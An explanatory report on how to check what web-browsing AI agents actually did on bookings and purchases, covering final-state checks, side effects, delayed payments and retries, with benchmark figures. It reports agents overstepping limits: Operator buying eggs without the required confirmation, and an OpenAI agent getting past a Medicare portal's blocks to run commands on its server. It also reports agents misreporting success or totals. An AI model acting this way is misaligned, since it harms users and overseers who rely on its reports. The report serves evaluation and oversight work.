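Hotels don't send a dispatch email as Amazon does. The message that commits the hotel depends on the terms of the hotel or booking site, and often on a few words in the message itself. "Your booking is confirmed" normally means that the hotel has accepted the booking. "We have received your request" means that the booking is still pending, even if the email includes a reference number and the right dates and price. The agent's report should quote the sentence that gives the booking's status word for word, because a paraphrase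 such as "the hotel confirmed your request" could describe either message.

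## The final state of the account

In final-state inspection, the checker reads the account itself after the run has ended, using the bookings list, the settings page or, with the right access, the database. The hotel's email describes one booking as it stood when the hotel's software wrote the message, but the bookings list covers the whole account as it is now. A duplicate therefore appears beside the original, and a booking the hotel has since declined will normally be missing or marked as declined. Computer B did much the same in Saltzer and colleagues' file transfer when it read the finished copy back from its own disk.

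The page has to be freshly loaded, because the agent's tab may still show what the agent typed or a list loaded before the booking went through. Opening the bookings list in a new window normally makes the browser request the data again.

### Obligations and invariants, written out

The rule by which BreakingWeb scored its runs is easy to state exactly. Call the state before the run S₀ and the state after it S₁. Each obligation (a required change) and each invariant (something that must stay as it was) is a yes-or-no test that compares the two. If each test counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, then for m obligations and n invariants

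pass = (o₁ × … × oₘ) × (v₁ × … × vₙ)

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so a perfect booking with unwanted insurance fails just as a missing booking does.

For the hotel room, the obligations are:

- the account has exactly one more reservation than before
- the new reservation is for one room and two adults, from 12 to 14 March
- its terms allow cancellation with a refund
- its total, including taxes and fees, is at most $400
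- its status is confirmed

The invariants are:

- every earlier reservation is unchanged
- the account has no other new orders, insurance policies or subscriptions
- the saved cards, addresses and contact settings are unchanged

Checking for one more suitable booking than before is safer than checking for one suitable booking. If an earlier attempt had already left a suitable booking in the account, a check of S₁ alone would pass an agent that did nothing. For this reason, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which tests agents on business software, runs its checks both before the agent starts and after it finishes.

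Suppose the request is "change my delivery address to 8 Mill Lane". The obligation is that the default delivery address is 8 Mill Lane, with the right postcode. The invariants include the billing address, which many shops also overwrite if a box stays ticked, and the destination of parcels already on their way. Whoever writes the check has to decide whether the agent should delete the old address or leave it in the address book, because the user did not specify.

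Checking invariants also requires a record from before the run. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a garden-plot tracker. The agent had to assign plot B3 to Rashida and "keep its initial status", which was Active in one version of the data and Dormant in another. One checking program written by a model had stored "Active" from the first version. On the second, it rejected a run that correctly left the plot Dormant and accepted one that changed it to Active. Another program by the same model read the starting status each time and judged every case correctly. A user who didn't look at the billing address before the run is in a similar position to the first program, because they can only compare the final address with what they remember.

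A check can't require the entire database to stay unchanged, because signing in may update the time of the last visit and a booking reduces the number of free rooms. A workable check therefore lists the side effects it allows, or requires only the things the user cares about to stay the same. It also helps to write down a few near misses that should fail, such as a booking for 12 to 15 March or the same room at a non-refundable rate. *ComponentBench* includes such negative cases with each of its tasks.

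### From a correct state to a correct run

It is tempting to argue that the final state is right, so the agent did the task right. The inference needs five premises:

1. The list of obligations and invariants is complete.
2. The checker has inspected every place that the agent could have changed.
3. The task does not depend on the route the agent took.
4. The state has settled.
5. Nobody else changed it.

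A list of tests can be incomplete. The hotel request does not name a town, so a room 300 km from where the user is going would pass every test above. Software checks have similar gaps. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, set in the file-storage service Box, a checking program classified all twelve main test cases correctly but then accepted a result with a required file missing, because it had recognized only eight of the nine files that met the instruction's definition.

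Checking the final state can miss changes in places that nobody inspects. For example, the agent might join the hotel chain's loyalty program to get a lower price. The program has its own website and account, so a user who looked only at the bookings list would see nothing wrong. Automatic checks also cover only what they are programmed to read. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a check for an issue tracker that reads an issue's title, body, state, labels and assignees back from the remote service after a change. It catches an unrequested change to any of those five fields, even when the agent has reached the requested goal, but it would miss a comment posted on the issue.

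A user may also care how the agent reached the final state. If the user told the agent to compare at least three hotels before booking, and it booked the first one it found, the account looks the same as if it had compared them. Only the recorded steps can show that it skipped the comparison.

The account may still change after the checker looks at it. The bookings page can show "Confirmed" in the afternoon, and the hotel can cancel the booking that night because the card company refused the charge.

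Finally, someone other than the agent may have produced the right state. Suppose the agent gives up on the payment page, and the user's partner, who shares the account, notices the missing booking and makes it. The user has a room, which may be all that matters for the trip, but anyone who counts this run as a success will trust the agent more than it deserves next time.

Gaps in the list and uninspected places are probably the most likely to mislead someone checking a single booking, because both involve things the person did not think of. The other three are easier to handle, because the user usually knows who else has the password, whether the instructions restricted the method, and whether the booking is still pending.

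### Comparing databases

Researchers who control the server can read the database directly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 business tasks in online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records through structured commands, not by clicking through web pages. Each attempt starts from the same data and runs in an isolated session, so nobody else can alter the result.

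When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a target state, first checking whether they differ at all and then comparing them field by field. The attempt fails if a record is missing, duplicated or has a wrong value, or if an unrelated record has changed. The order in which the agent looked things up doesn't matter. On the hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 68% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5 passed 50%. Claude Opus 5 had the best average across all five areas.

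Li and colleagues kept only tasks with a single correct final state. The hotel request in this report has many, since any suitable hotel would do, so a checker would have to test conditions like the ones listed above instead of comparing the account with one target state. For 30 of the 507 tasks, the database could not show everything that mattered, so a model also judged the agent's final reply. Some of these tasks required the agent not to reveal confidential information about a hotel, and a booking record would not show whether it had. In the other 477, an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass.

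*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser comparison, which can accept several correct results. Fara-1.5 is a family of small web-browsing models from Microsoft, whose developers needed to select successful runs for training. They built six imitation services, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. For each task that changes data, they save the database before and after the run, and a tool called sqldiff lists every row that differs. A language model then judges whether the differences match the intended change "and nothing else".

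For a hotel site, such a list might contain a new row in the reservations table, a new row in the payments table, and a lower count of free rooms. A fourth entry, in the table of newsletter subscribers, would reveal a side effect that no confirmation page mentioned. The method depends on the judge correctly deciding that the lower room count is harmless and the newsletter subscription is not. Awadallah and colleagues found these verdicts less noisy than those of the judge they use on live websites, where they have no database to read and rely on recordings of the run. They use the database method wherever they can build a suitable imitation of the service.

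A before-and-after comparison is also useful when the agent admits failure. In *LegacyWorld*, Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 28 Windows tasks, many of them in medical and accounting software, and sorted the runs by whether the agent reported success and whether it left the monitored data in an acceptable state. In one run, the agent reported success and returned a plausible patient record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Kimi K2.5, working from instructions written by experts, reported success on 20 of the 28 tasks, but on 8 of those 20 it had left a wrong state or returned a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 never left an unwanted change, but it completed only one task. Each agent tried each task once, so these counts are too small to rank the models. They do show that a failed run may leave the data unchanged, so that the user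 can simply try again, or may leave a half-finished change that has to be found and repaired first.

Ning and colleagues tested checks that use the services' programming interfaces with only the access an ordinary signed-in user has. They compared two ways of using the model DeepSeek Flash to check 99 faulty results and 36 correct ones. The model either wrote a checking program in advance or inspected each result afresh.

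| | Program written in advance | Fresh inspection by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results accepted | 3.5% | 31.7% |
| Correct results accepted | 77.8% | 98.6% |

The program sometimes rejected work that was fine. The fresh inspection rarely did, but it missed nearly a third of the faults. On a different set of results, from agents' ordinary work, the fresh inspection did better than the program. The researchers created the faults in the table by altering successful results, so most of each result was correct. A person glancing at a bookings page may well also miss one wrong detail among many right ones, which is a reason to write down the conditions before looking.

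### How often recorded failures are wrong

Checks of the final state can also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models read every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

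The failure verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3%. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the check rejected it. In the other seven, the task was broken, so the agent had no fair chance.

| Benchmark | What its check inspects | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files and application state on a virtual computer | 57 | 10 (17.5%) |
| WebArena | The agent's answer, the page address and page contents | 23 | 5 (21.7%) |
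| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual checks | 23 | 3 (13.0%) |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow, a business platform | 24 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | The agent's answer against a reference answer | 23 | 5 (21.7%) |

WorkArena's result seems to strongly support checking service records, but it comes from only 24 runs. If one in ten of its failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of this size would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. In one further WorkArena run, the evidence was too unclear to settle the verdict.

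OSWorld also inspects the final state, but it did much worse. Its checks rejected eight valid solutions that its programmers had not anticipated, and two of its tasks were broken. One required the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery information. Inspecting the final state evidently isn't enough if the check accepts only one of several correct states. A ServiceNow field may be easier to check because it often has just one right value, whereas a document or spreadsheet can be correct in several ways.

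The 15.3% is uncertain. On the 104 runs that everybody reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group. If we take the figures at face value, false rejections make agents look somewhat worse than they are. If an agent has a recorded success rate of 60% and 10.7% of its recorded failures were really successes (16 of 150), its true rate would be about 64%.

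That calculation counts every recorded success as genuine. Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so they did not check for false acceptance.

*Veritas* (2026) provides some evidence on that side, though not from web tasks. Its researchers corrupted correct outputs and ran the official tests on them. In 6 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the final-state tests accepted an output that a further review found defective. The same happened in 3 of 70 scientific tasks. These counts measure how many of the tests can miss a defect, not how often agents produce defects that the tests would miss.

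### What a user can inspect without the database

An ordinary user can make a reduced version of the same comparison using the account's pages. For the hotel booking, these steps should be enough in most cases. The times are rough estimates for someone already signed in.

1. Before the run, take a screenshot of the bookings list and the account settings (20 seconds).
2. After the run, open the bookings list in a new window and count the upcoming bookings (20 seconds).
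3. Open the new booking and read its place, dates, guests, cancellation terms, total and status (45 seconds).
4. Look at the site's pages for other orders, subscriptions and saved cards, and compare the settings with the screenshot (45 seconds).

This comes to a little over two minutes, compared with twelve minutes to book the room by hand. Signing in can easily add another minute, especially with a code sent by text message. A site that puts insurance, car hire and hotel bookings in three different places can also add a minute.

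The user won't be able to check some of the invariants from the account alone. If the agent booked through an intermediary, calling the hotel is the surest way to find out whether its own system has the reservation. The user also can't see whether the site passed their email address to a partner. *AgentEval* (2026) handles such gaps with three verdicts. A run passes if the evidence shows that every obligation was met, fails if it shows a violation, and is otherwise unknown. A user who has seen the right booking but could not find the cancellation terms should likewise treat the refundable rate as unknown and look further.

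The saving is much smaller for the new delivery address. Changing it by hand takes about a minute. Reading the default address afterwards takes 15 seconds and shows whether the agent made the requested change, but opening the billing details and each parcel still on its way could easily take another 45. The whole check would then take as long as changing the address by hand.

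## Side effects outside the requested result

A careful user could list the hotel request's five obligations in a minute. The invariants are much harder to list, because "nothing else changes" covers every account, inbox and form the agent could have reached during the run, and a user checks only the places that come to mind. Reading the new booking more closely doesn't help, since the booking page doesn't show whether the agent also signed the user up for a newsletter.

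Checking for some side effects can leave most of the risk in place. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a booking run could cause 40 different unwanted changes, each with an independent 1% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If a user checks for ten of them and finds nothing, the chance that at least one of the other 30 happened is still 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. In practice, the ten that a user thinks of are probably more likely than the rest, so the check would remove more of the risk than this. But the user can't tell how much more, because nobody has the full list.

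*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* compares the server's data before and after a run. An ordinary user can't do that, so it helps to know where each kind of side effect leaves a trace.

### Where to look for each kind

Some side effects appear in the same account as the booking. Others appear in other places the user can open, and the rest leave nothing the user can inspect afterwards.

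| Side effect of the hotel booking | Where it leaves a trace | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| A second booking | The same account | Count the upcoming bookings |
| Insurance on the hotel's bill | The same account | Read the itemized total |
| Insurance from another company | The card account, the inbox | A card alert |
| A newsletter or loyalty program | The inbox | Look through new mail |
| A saved card | Payment settings of the site or the browser | Open the settings |
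| A message to the hotel | The site's message page or the sent folder | Open both |
| A phone number typed into an optional field | Often nowhere the user can see | Only the trajectory or the site's log |
| Terms accepted | Often nowhere the user can see | Only the trajectory or the site's log |
| Private files opened | The files stay as they were | Only the trajectory or the storage service's log |

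Side effects in the same account are quick to find because the user is already there to check the booking. Those elsewhere each take little time to check, but the user needs a reason to look. Two checks cover many of them at once. A card alert shows a charge from any seller and takes none of the user's time until it goes off. Looking through all mail received since the run began will often turn up welcome messages from newsletters, loyalty programs and free trials, though it won't reveal a service that sends no email.

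Better searching won't help with the bottom three rows. Suppose the booking form has an optional field for a mobile number, and the agent fills it in from the user's browser profile. The hotel now has the number and may pass it on, but nothing in the user's accounts has changed. The trajectory would show the agent typing the number. Likewise, an agent that looks through the user's cloud storage for a passport scan leaves every file as it was. If the storage service logs who opened each file, it may well list the agent's visits under the user's name.

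The harm a side effect does has little to do with how hard it is to find. A duplicate $396 booking appears in the bookings list, but sending a passport number to the wrong company could cost far more without showing up in any record.

### The $31 eggs

In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He described the result in the Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He had logged the agent in to his grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there. The agent found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to see the final price, but it switched to another service, Instacart, and he walked away from his computer.

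A few minutes later, his card app alerted him to a purchase. The agent had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. Delivery, service and priority fees, a tip and a bag fee brought the total to $31.43.

Fowler had asked for information, so a check on the requested result would have meant comparing egg prices, not looking for new orders. The agent reported the purchase afterwards, but it gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler suspected that the checkout screen had obscured some of the fees. He learned of the purchase from the card alert, so he didn't have to suspect a problem first.

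Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI told the Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was apparently not the only case. Agents have changed a lot since then, and one purchase can't show how often this happens, but it is still a good reason to keep card alerts on, even with an agent that is supposed to ask first.

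### Files opened on a Medicare portal

Fowler's egg purchase left a charge, an order and eventually a carton on his doorstep, but a case from June 2026 left almost no trace. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program.

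The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. According to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the defense minister said the portal contained only aggregated data on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

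Someone who received the agent's answer could have checked every spending figure in it without learning any of this. Reading a file does not alter it, and although the test file did change the server, finding it would have required access to the server and a reason to look. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

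OpenAI found the intrusion through a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, 88 days after the run.

Even when a trajectory contains the evidence, somebody has to read it. The affected party may depend on the agent's developer to do so and to share what it finds. According to Computertrends' *Austrália zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report on the aftermath, companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. The Australian government plans to propose a law in 2027 that would make reporting compulsory.

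An agent booking a hotel room could read private emails while searching the inbox for a login code. This is a more ordinary side effect than breaking into a server, which such an agent is very unlikely to do, but the user would have just as little evidence of it afterwards.

### How often a completed task comes with something extra

Two groups of researchers have measured how often agents complete a task but do something else wrong. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, attached rules to 375 tasks in three business applications, which manage software projects, an online shop and customer records. The rules, 3,057 in all, include never deleting records, asking before submitting a form, and not using the user's personal phone number. Let C be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and let V be the number of times it broke a rule. The score for the task, which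 the researchers call completion under policy, is

CuP = C if V = 0, and 0 otherwise

Three agents completed an average of 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of completed tasks involved at least one broken rule. The gap was smallest for the weakest agent, WebVoyager, which completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without breaking a rule. Levy and colleagues say this is because it seldom got far enough for the rules to apply. The rate of completion without breaking a rule fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although the completion rate regardless of rules hardly changed.

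Not all of these violations are side effects. For example, an agent that deletes the right record without asking for consent has broken a rule but caused no side effect. About 70% of the violations concerned either asking for consent or "strict execution", which includes not inventing data.

Several of the benchmark's checks therefore use the trajectory. One program searches what the agent typed during the run for a forbidden phone number. Another compares every input with the correct values, which exposes an invented email address. Someone has to write these rules beforehand, so even this benchmark can't count a side effect that its designers did not foresee. The three agents were also fairly old, all running on GPT-4o, and a task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded.

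In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested web agents on dark patterns, which are deceptive designs that steer people into decisions they did not intend to make. The researchers built TrickyArena, a set of four imitation websites, and gave six agents tasks on pages with one dark pattern each. On one page, the shop silently added a warranty to the cart with any product. On another, a pop-up for a free trial had a prominent button to accept and a small "x" to close it. The agents fell for the pattern in 41% of runs on average.

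The table below shows how the runs divided for three of the agents. The last row is the share of completed tasks in which the agent also fell for the pattern.

| | BrowserUse | Skyvern | Agent-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task, avoided the pattern | 13.6% | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Completed the task, fell for the pattern | 46.2% | 40.5% | 8.3% |
| Failed the task, fell for the pattern | 23.1% | 31.8% | 3.8% |
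| Failed the task, avoided the pattern | 17.0% | 11.7% | 66.3% |
| Fell for the pattern, among completed tasks | 77% | 72% | 28% |

BrowserUse completed its task in many runs, but it fell for the pattern in 77% of them. A user who checked only whether the task was complete would have accepted these runs. Agent-E fell for the pattern less often, mostly because it failed before the pattern could affect it. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which the weaker agents had failed the task and avoided the pattern, and in most of them the agent had got stuck or had not reached the relevant step.

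In one run, BrowserUse had to retrieve the first sentence of a news article from a page with four dark patterns. It opened several pop-ups at once and, while they were open, clicked "donate now" on an unrelated political advertisement. A user checking the sentence against the article would have had no reason to suspect the click.

The ticked insurance box in the hotel example is the same kind of design. *SusBench* (2025) also tests agents on preselected options, and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) includes a checkbox with misleading wording.

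Newer models do better on the TrickyArena sites but still fall for dark patterns. In *Before Acting, Change the State*, an agent using GPT-5.6-Luna completed 80.7% of the tasks with one dark pattern, but only 60.2% without falling for it, so about a quarter of its completed tasks had an unwanted result. With several patterns on a site, the figures were 66.2% and 38.2%, and 42% of completed tasks had an unwanted result. The agent was not one of the six in the earlier study, so the improvement may not come from the model alone.

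Every task in these tests had at least one trap, so the rates overstate the danger on an honest website. But Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer protection networks, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined.

### Giving the agent less to touch

The user can also make some side effects impossible, which is often easier than looking for them. Suppose the agent books the hotel from a new account on the booking site, with its own email address and a single-use card limited to $400. If the room costs $396 and the site charges the card immediately, only $4 remains, so the card company will decline a second prepaid room or a separate $18 insurance policy. Any newsletters go to the address used only for bookings. The user then has one bookings list, one inbox and one card to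 check. If these limits reduced the 40 possible side effects in the made-up example to 12, the chance of at least one would drop from 33% to about 11% before the user had checked anything.

A limit enforced outside the agent may hold when the agent fails to follow its own. Operator was supposed to ask before buying and did not, but an Instacart account with no saved card would probably have stopped the purchase at checkout. Warnings in the instructions are even weaker. In a small test, Ersoy and colleagues told agents about a specific dark pattern and how to avoid it, and the agents still fell for it 43% of the time. Limits outside the agent can also fail. Albanese said that the Medicare portal had blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks. Withholding passwords would not have helped, because the agent didn't need one.

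For a hotel booking, these limits have more ordinary gaps:

- A cap restricts the amount and not the purpose. A $376 room with $18 of insurance comes to $394, which is under the limit.
- Many refundable rates charge nothing until arrival. The card then can't stop a second booking, and a single-use card may no longer work when the hotel tries to charge it in March.
- With a separate email address, the user may miss the one message that matters, such as a notice that the hotel has cancelled.
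- The agent still needs the user's name and contact details to book, so it can still type them into the wrong form or accept terms the user would have refused.

Signing out of email and cloud storage in the agent's browser would help protect private files, but the agent then can't fetch a login code by itself, so the user has to be there to enter it. Anthropic's rule that Claude in Chrome may not make purchases goes furthest, since it is meant to prevent all unwanted orders, but the user then has to book the room by hand.

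Software can also correct a page before the agent acts on it. *Before Acting, Change the State* introduces a program called Veer, which predicts what the agent's next click would cause and compares this with what the user authorized. Clicking "Checkout" is a reasonable step in buying a water bottle, but it also buys a warranty if the shop has slipped one into the cart. Veer plans how to remove the warranty, carries out the plan while checking that each step has worked, and then lets the agent continue. With one dark pattern on the site, Veer raised the share of tasks completed without an unwanted result from 60.2% to 85.2%. With several, the share rose from 38.2% to 67.6%, and the agent still fell for at least one pattern in 14.7% of runs. Veer works only from what the browser shows, so it can miss a consequence that the site does not reveal.

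The user's own limits also take time to set up. If setting up the new account, address and card takes ten minutes and saves two minutes of checking per booking, the user recovers that time only at the fifth booking. For a single room that takes twelve minutes to book by hand, turning on card alerts and looking through the new mail is the better choice.

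## Transactions that are settled hours or days later

All the checks so far examine a booking at one moment, usually soon after the agent has stopped. Some tasks have a delayed outcome, which means that events after the run decide whether it succeeded. For example, a hotel that has only received a request may accept it that evening or decline it the next day, so the user can end up without a room even if the agent did every step properly.

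### The stages of a purchase

A purchase usually goes through the stages below, although sellers combine some of them or change their order.

| Stage | In the hotel example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The browser has sent the booking | The server may never receive it |
| Acknowledged | The hotel's system has the request | The hotel may decline |
| Payment authorized | The card company has reserved $396 | The reservation of money may lapse |
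| Accepted | The hotel has committed itself to the booking | The hotel may cancel if the payment fails |
| Captured | The hotel has taken the money | The amount may be wrong |
| Fulfilled | The guests have stayed in the room | Late charges may follow |

Besides these stages, the transaction has a deadline for the user to cancel and get the money back. The usual confirmation shows that the seller has acknowledged or accepted the order. Amazon's British site sends a separate email for each. The confirmation often doesn't show whether the seller has already taken the money.

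Flights have a further stage because the ticket is issued after the seat is reserved. In AirGateway's *BookingPad Orders*, a guide to a flight-booking tool, "On Hold" means the reservation exists but nobody has paid. "Issuing" means the payment has gone through or been authorized, but the ticket number has not arrived. The e-ticket is the document to look for. It shows that the passenger has paid and is entitled to fly, according to Duffel's *We now return documents (for example e-tickets) with orders*.

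Duffel's software lets travel sites book flights, and its *Holding Orders and Paying Later* explains what happens to an unpaid reservation. The airline releases the seat after the payment deadline, and the price can change before then unless the airline has guaranteed it. The order's "awaiting_payment" field changes to "false" when the customer pays, but also when the deadline passes without payment. A program that read only this field could mistake a lost seat for a paid one, so Duffel recommends checking for the e-ticket as well.

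### Authorization and capture

Card payments often happen in two steps. Authorization reserves an amount on the customer's card, and capture takes the money. According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, hotels often authorize the full payment before a guest arrives and capture it when the guest checks out. Capturing less than the authorized amount automatically releases the rest of the hold.

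Stripe's standard limit on a hold is seven days for online payments that the customer starts with Visa, Mastercard, American Express or Discover, and four days and 18 hours for Visa payments that the merchant starts. When the hold expires, the money becomes available to the customer again and the payment's status changes to "canceled". Merchants can get longer holds for some payments. PayPal lets them reserve funds for up to 29 days, though capture is most likely to succeed in the first three.

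Suppose the agent books the room on 10 February. A standard hold would lapse on 17 February, more than three weeks before the guests arrive. If the hotel plans to charge the card later, the $396 could then disappear from the user's pending payments while the reservation remains in place. It could also disappear because the hotel cancelled the reservation, so the user has to check the booking itself.

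Stripe warns that some card statements don't clearly distinguish holds from captured payments, so two entries of $396 may belong to one booking. The user should count the reservations before complaining about a double charge.

The same status name can mean different things on different sites. WooCommerce, software for online shops, marks an order "On Hold" when the card payment has been authorized but not captured. In AirGateway's tool, the same words mean that nobody has paid at all. An agent that reports "the order is on hold" should also report what that status means on the site.

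Orders that agents place through dedicated shopping channels may skip the waiting period. According to *Handle orders from agents*, Stripe captures the payment immediately after the purchase by default, although the seller can switch to manual capture. If the customer cancels after an immediate capture, the seller has to refund the payment.

### Refunds, waiting lists and free trials

If a user asks the agent to cancel the room and get the money back, the agent can cancel in a minute, but the refund may take weeks. *Post-booking management integration*, Booking.com's guidance for developers, tells them not to treat a service as cancelled until the cancellation is confirmed, which may require fetching the order again. Under the airline rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service, refunds are due within 5 to 7 business days. For real flights, Foster's *Airlines owe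 credit card refunds within 7 business days for canceled flights* gives the US limits as seven business days for credit cards and 20 calendar days for other payments. "Refunded $396" in an agent's report can at best mean that the seller has agreed to pay.

An agent told to join a waiting list has succeeded once the user's name is on it, but an agent told to get a place has not. If a place comes up and the user has only a day to accept it, they can lose it by missing the email, even if the agent completed the application properly.

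Applications that need manual review also have a delay between submission and a decision. Embeddables, which makes software for online forms, describes placing a hold on a customer's card while someone decides whether to approve a prescription. The customer would see a pending payment before anyone had approved the prescription.

A free trial can look right in the account on the first day, then start charging unless someone cancels it. If the agent accepted a trial by mistake while booking the hotel, the user won't get a card alert until the first payment, perhaps a month later. The welcome email comes sooner, so the user should check it for the date of the first charge as soon as it arrives.

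### When no reply comes

A delayed outcome is hardest to handle when the agent doesn't know whether it has placed an order at all. The agent clicks "Book", the page hangs, and after a minute the browser gives up. Besides the lost reply described earlier, the request itself may have got lost, or the server may still be working on it. All three look the same in the browser, but clicking again has different results:

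| What happened | If the agent clicks again | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The request got lost | One booking | No booking |
| The reply got lost | Two bookings | One booking |
| The server is still working | Probably two bookings | One booking, a little later |

Neither choice is safe in every row. Checking the bookings list first distinguishes a lost request from a lost reply, but it doesn't distinguish a lost request from a server that is still working, because the list is empty in both cases.

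*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests how agents cause duplicates. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got no reply in time. It listed the recent posts and then published again. The first request took effect late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported that the task was complete. GPT-6 Astra faced the same kind of fault and ended with one post. Single runs can't show which model is more careful, but Claude's run shows that an agent can create a duplicate even if it checks before retrying.

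The idempotency key described earlier avoids this, because a server that receives the same key again returns the stored result. Adyen promises in *API idempotency* that a payment retried with the same key after a timeout will charge the customer only once. In another run in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Claude Opus 5.5 sent a key with a Mastodon post, repeated the request after a timeout without checking whether the first had gone through, and still published only one post.

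An idempotency key must stay the same across retries and differ between separate orders. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. A program could then retry today's booking under the same key and make an identical booking next month under a new one. Stripe stores failures as well as successes, so retrying a failed request with the same key can return the same error.

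Without an idempotency key, the server can't reliably detect repeated orders by comparing requests. Bhayani points out in *Designing Idempotent API Endpoints for Payments* that a trivial formatting change can make the same order look different. Two identical requests can also both be genuine, since a customer may want two rooms of the same type for the same nights.

Stripe expects the key in a header, a part of the request that the page doesn't display, so an agent clicking through the page has nowhere to enter it. Often the request to the payment company also comes from the hotel site's server, not the user's browser. The server may protect its own retries with a key, but if the browser sends two bookings, the server may treat them as separate orders and create a key for each, in which case the payment company correctly charges the card twice.

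Without a key, the agent should check the bookings list and the inbox, wait, and check both again before clicking again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* recommends retrying only after checking that the action has not succeeded, and acknowledges that this leaves a small risk of duplicates. *RetryBench* (2026) evaluates the decision to retry separately from its effects, so a retry without good grounds counts as an error even if it creates no duplicate. A user can't detect that error from an account that shows a single booking.

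### Tests of agents that have to wait

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026), the benchmark closest to this problem, puts the agent on the seller's side. It simulates 321 orders in which the payment company's records, the merchant's accounts and the bank feed can disagree for minutes at a time. The agent has to decide whether to ship the goods, charge again, refund or wait. It can check an authoritative source, but that source returns "unknown" until the payment has succeeded or failed. In one task, the payment settles after five minutes, but the message that should update the payment company's records is lost. An agent that reads only those records and charges again under a new key makes the customer pay twice.

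Sharma also built 45 pairs of orders that look identical when the agent has to decide, although one payment will succeed and the other will fail. A simple program that shipped at the first sign of payment had the second-best accuracy of nine, at 65.7%, because most payments do settle, but it lost the most money on the pairs. A program that waited for a final answer from the authoritative source before taking any irreversible step was right in 85.4% of cases. Nearly all its losses came from orders whose payment settled after the shipping deadline, where waiting could not help. On a smaller set of orders, language models were right as often as the cautious program but lost about twice as much money.

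Agents also have trouble waiting. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 100 tasks such as watching an inbox and responding when a certain message arrives. GPT-5.4 completed 75 tasks with a tool that watched the page for changes, and 68 when it could only pause for a set time and look again. When the researchers stretched the tasks from 10 minutes to as many as 40, it completed 69 with the tool, at a median cost of $0.48 per task, and 56 without it, at $4.65. Most failures without the tool happened because the agent gave up too early.

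One task in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is to order a cab if colleagues haven't replied within three minutes. The best of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, passed 8.5% of such timed tasks. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting passed none, but it passed 34.4% when the simulated clock ignored its thinking time, so it often failed because it was too slow. Such delays matter little when the agent is waiting for a hotel that replies the next day.

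Two shop simulations cover longer periods. *MerchantBench* (2026) sets at the start whether an order will end in a cancellation or refund, but the agent doesn't learn this until it happens. *RetailBench* (2026) measures how many delayed events, such as returns, the agent looks into or acts on within seven days. Neither these two nor the other three benchmarks follow a shopper's order from the website to its delivery or refund, so they can't show how often a booking completed by an agent later fails.

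### How long an error stays cheap to undo

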